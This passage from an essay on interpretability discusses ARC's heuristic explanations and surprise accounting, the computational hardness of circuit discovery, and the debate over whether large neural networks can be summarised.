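The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded this work on proofs, concluded that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes heuristic explanations instead. These estimate a network's behaviour by presuming that quantities are independent until somebody points out a connection. Mathematicians reason this way about the digits of π. Nobody has proved that a tenth of them are zeros, but that is the best estimate because the digits have no known pattern.

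The same reasoning works for a network. Let x1 and x2 be independent inputs, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Unit A is active when 3·x1 + 4·x2 is positive, and unit B when 4·x1 − 3·x2 is positive. Each is active for half of all inputs. If we assume the units are independent, both are active for ½ × ½ = 25% of inputs, which is exactly right.

Now give B the weights −3 and −4. It is still active half the time, so the presumption still gives 25%, but the true figure is 0, because B's sum is always the negative of A's. We can discover this from the weights without running the network. The correlation between the sums is

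ρ = (3·(−3) + 4·(−4)) / (5·5) = −1

where each 5 is the length of a unit's weight vector, √(3² + 4²). The share of inputs for which both units are active is ¼ + arcsin(ρ)/(2π), which is 0 when ρ = −1. If B has the weights 4 and 3 instead, ρ is 0.96 and the share is 45%.

Unlike a proof's conclusion, a heuristic estimate may change whenever we notice another connection. It does not guarantee anything, but it may be much closer to the truth than what a proof guarantees. ARC reports that its heuristic explanation of the transformers that find the largest number estimated their accuracy much more closely than the proofs did.

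Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) developed the method further at ARC in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Their program estimates a multilayer perceptron's average output from its weights by calculating the means, correlations and, if necessary, more detailed statistics of each layer's activations from those of the layer before. They compared it with sampling, which averages the network's outputs on random inputs, using the same amount of computation for both. With 256 units per layer, the best versions had a squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times smaller for four. For eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

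The method is particularly good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. With enough computation for 5,695 random inputs, an event with a probability of 1 in 570,000 will probably never occur in the sample, so sampling gives almost no information about it. The ARC program estimated such probabilities with an error of less than 30%.

But all these networks had random weights and had learned nothing. Wu and colleagues leave trained networks as an open problem, and expect that a program would need a record of the training to find the structure that training creates. They conjecture that with such a record, reasoning from the weights could match any other way of estimating a network's behaviour. They acknowledge that this conjecture is bold, and success on random networks is only weak evidence for it.

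### Whether shortness is part of explanation

On Hempel's account, the brute-force proof explains a network's accuracy as well as a shorter proof does, since both are valid deductions. But after checking all 1,024 inputs of the ten-input network, we would still not know why it succeeds. The shorter proof gives the reason, which is that only the number of ones in the input matters. Its shortness is a sign that it uses a pattern, but shortness alone is not enough. The shortest proof only guarantees an accuracy of at least 0%, which is true of any network and so explains nothing about this one.

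ARC combines length and accuracy in a measure it calls surprise accounting. The measure adds the bits needed to state an explanation to the bits of surprise that remain once we accept it. ARC's example is a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs, whose two halves feed into a final OR gate. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. Without an explanation, each output carries one bit of surprise, for a total of 256 bits.

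The final OR gate partly explains why the circuit always outputs TRUE. If the gate's two inputs are independent and each is true half the time, it outputs TRUE with probability ¾. Noting the gate takes 1 bit and leaves 256·log2(1/0.75), or about 106 bits, of surprise. The full explanation is that the bottom half of the circuit computes the opposite of the top half, so one of them is always true. Including the pattern of gates that makes them opposites brings the explanation to 23 bits and leaves no surprise.

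On this measure, an explanation can be long, but it should be no longer than necessary. If a network has memorised unrelated facts, a long table may be the best explanation of its answers. *Evaluating Explanations* similarly treats the efficiency of a proof as a measure of simplicity, and holds that simplicity makes an explanation better. A positivist can accept this, because Hempel's conditions determine what counts as an explanation, not which explanation is best.

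### How hard it is to find a circuit

A short explanation may exist even if nobody can find it. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved that many versions of the search for a circuit in a multilayer perceptron are intractable, meaning that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can solve every case in a reasonable time. Many remain intractable even if the researcher accepts an approximate answer, though some more modest searches are tractable. Williams and colleagues list the paper among the significant critiques of mechanistic interpretability.

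Turning a logical puzzle into a network shows where the difficulty comes from. The unit 1 − ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 if the condition "a or b or not c" holds, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a puzzle has m such conditions. We give the network one of these units for each condition, add their values, subtract m − 1 and apply ReLU. The output is then 1 if an input meets every condition, and 0 otherwise. A circuit that always outputs 0 therefore reproduces this network if and only if the puzzle has no solution. If we had a method that always found the smallest faithful circuit, we could use it to determine whether any given puzzle of this kind has a solution, and computer scientists believe that no fast method can do this.

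The same construction limits how short some proofs can be. We can prove that a puzzle has a solution by writing the solution down, but to prove that it has none, we have to rule out every input. Most computer scientists believe that for some unsolvable puzzles, no short proof can do this. So some networks probably have simple behaviour that no short derivation from their weights can establish.

These results concern the worst case and do not show that trained networks are among the hard cases. Engineers routinely solve very large puzzles of this kind, because those that arise in practice often have structure that a program can exploit. Training may also produce such structure, as it did in the transformers that find the largest number. A researcher who accepts a circuit that may not be the smallest can also use a simpler method. For a single input, she can remove units one at a time and restore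 each one whose removal changes the output, which takes 1,000 runs for 1,000 units. The theorems rule out a fast method that always finds the best circuit, but not methods that usually find a good one.

### Whether a large model is too complicated to summarise

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the problem lies in the models themselves. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, but a person can grasp perhaps a paragraph, less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, they argue, engineers could probably have built a far simpler model. They cite Geoffrey Hinton's similar remark that if simple rules were enough to recognise a pedestrian in a picture, somebody would have solved the problem long ago.

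Hendrycks and Hiscott add that a summary leaves out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They cite a 2023 study in which researchers spent months finding a group of units in Chinchilla that seemed to perform a task. The units did worse when the task's format changed slightly, so they explained at best part of how the model does the task. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns across many units, much as meteorologists study weather systems without tracing molecules. Williams and colleagues reply that researchers can look for mechanisms without having to describe the smallest parts.

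The argument about size is convincing for a summary of a whole model. The transformers that find the largest number support it, because a sentence describes their mechanism and a one-line program could replace them. But the argument does not apply to an explanation of one answer or one ability. "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" explains much of why Claude answered "Austin", and nobody could replace Claude with that sentence. Méloux and colleagues say the field's key assumption is that a simpler algorithm than the full network can explain its behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further and propose that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. Both claims could be true of some abilities and false of others.

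The objection about unusual cases is harder to answer, because a partial explanation may leave out the case that matters. A machine-checked proof might answer it, since the proof must cover every input. A person could read the general argument and the description of the mechanism, and leave the two million operations to a computer. Mathematicians have accepted proofs of this kind since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check the many cases in their proof of the four-colour theorem.

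So far, this answer works only for small networks. Even for these, a guarantee of 95.3% leaves about 787,000 of the 16.8 million sequences uncovered, and the unusual cases may be among them. For large networks, ARC considers provable guarantees unworkable as a long-term goal. A heuristic estimate could replace them, but it could also be wrong about an unusual case if nobody has noticed the connection that produces that case.
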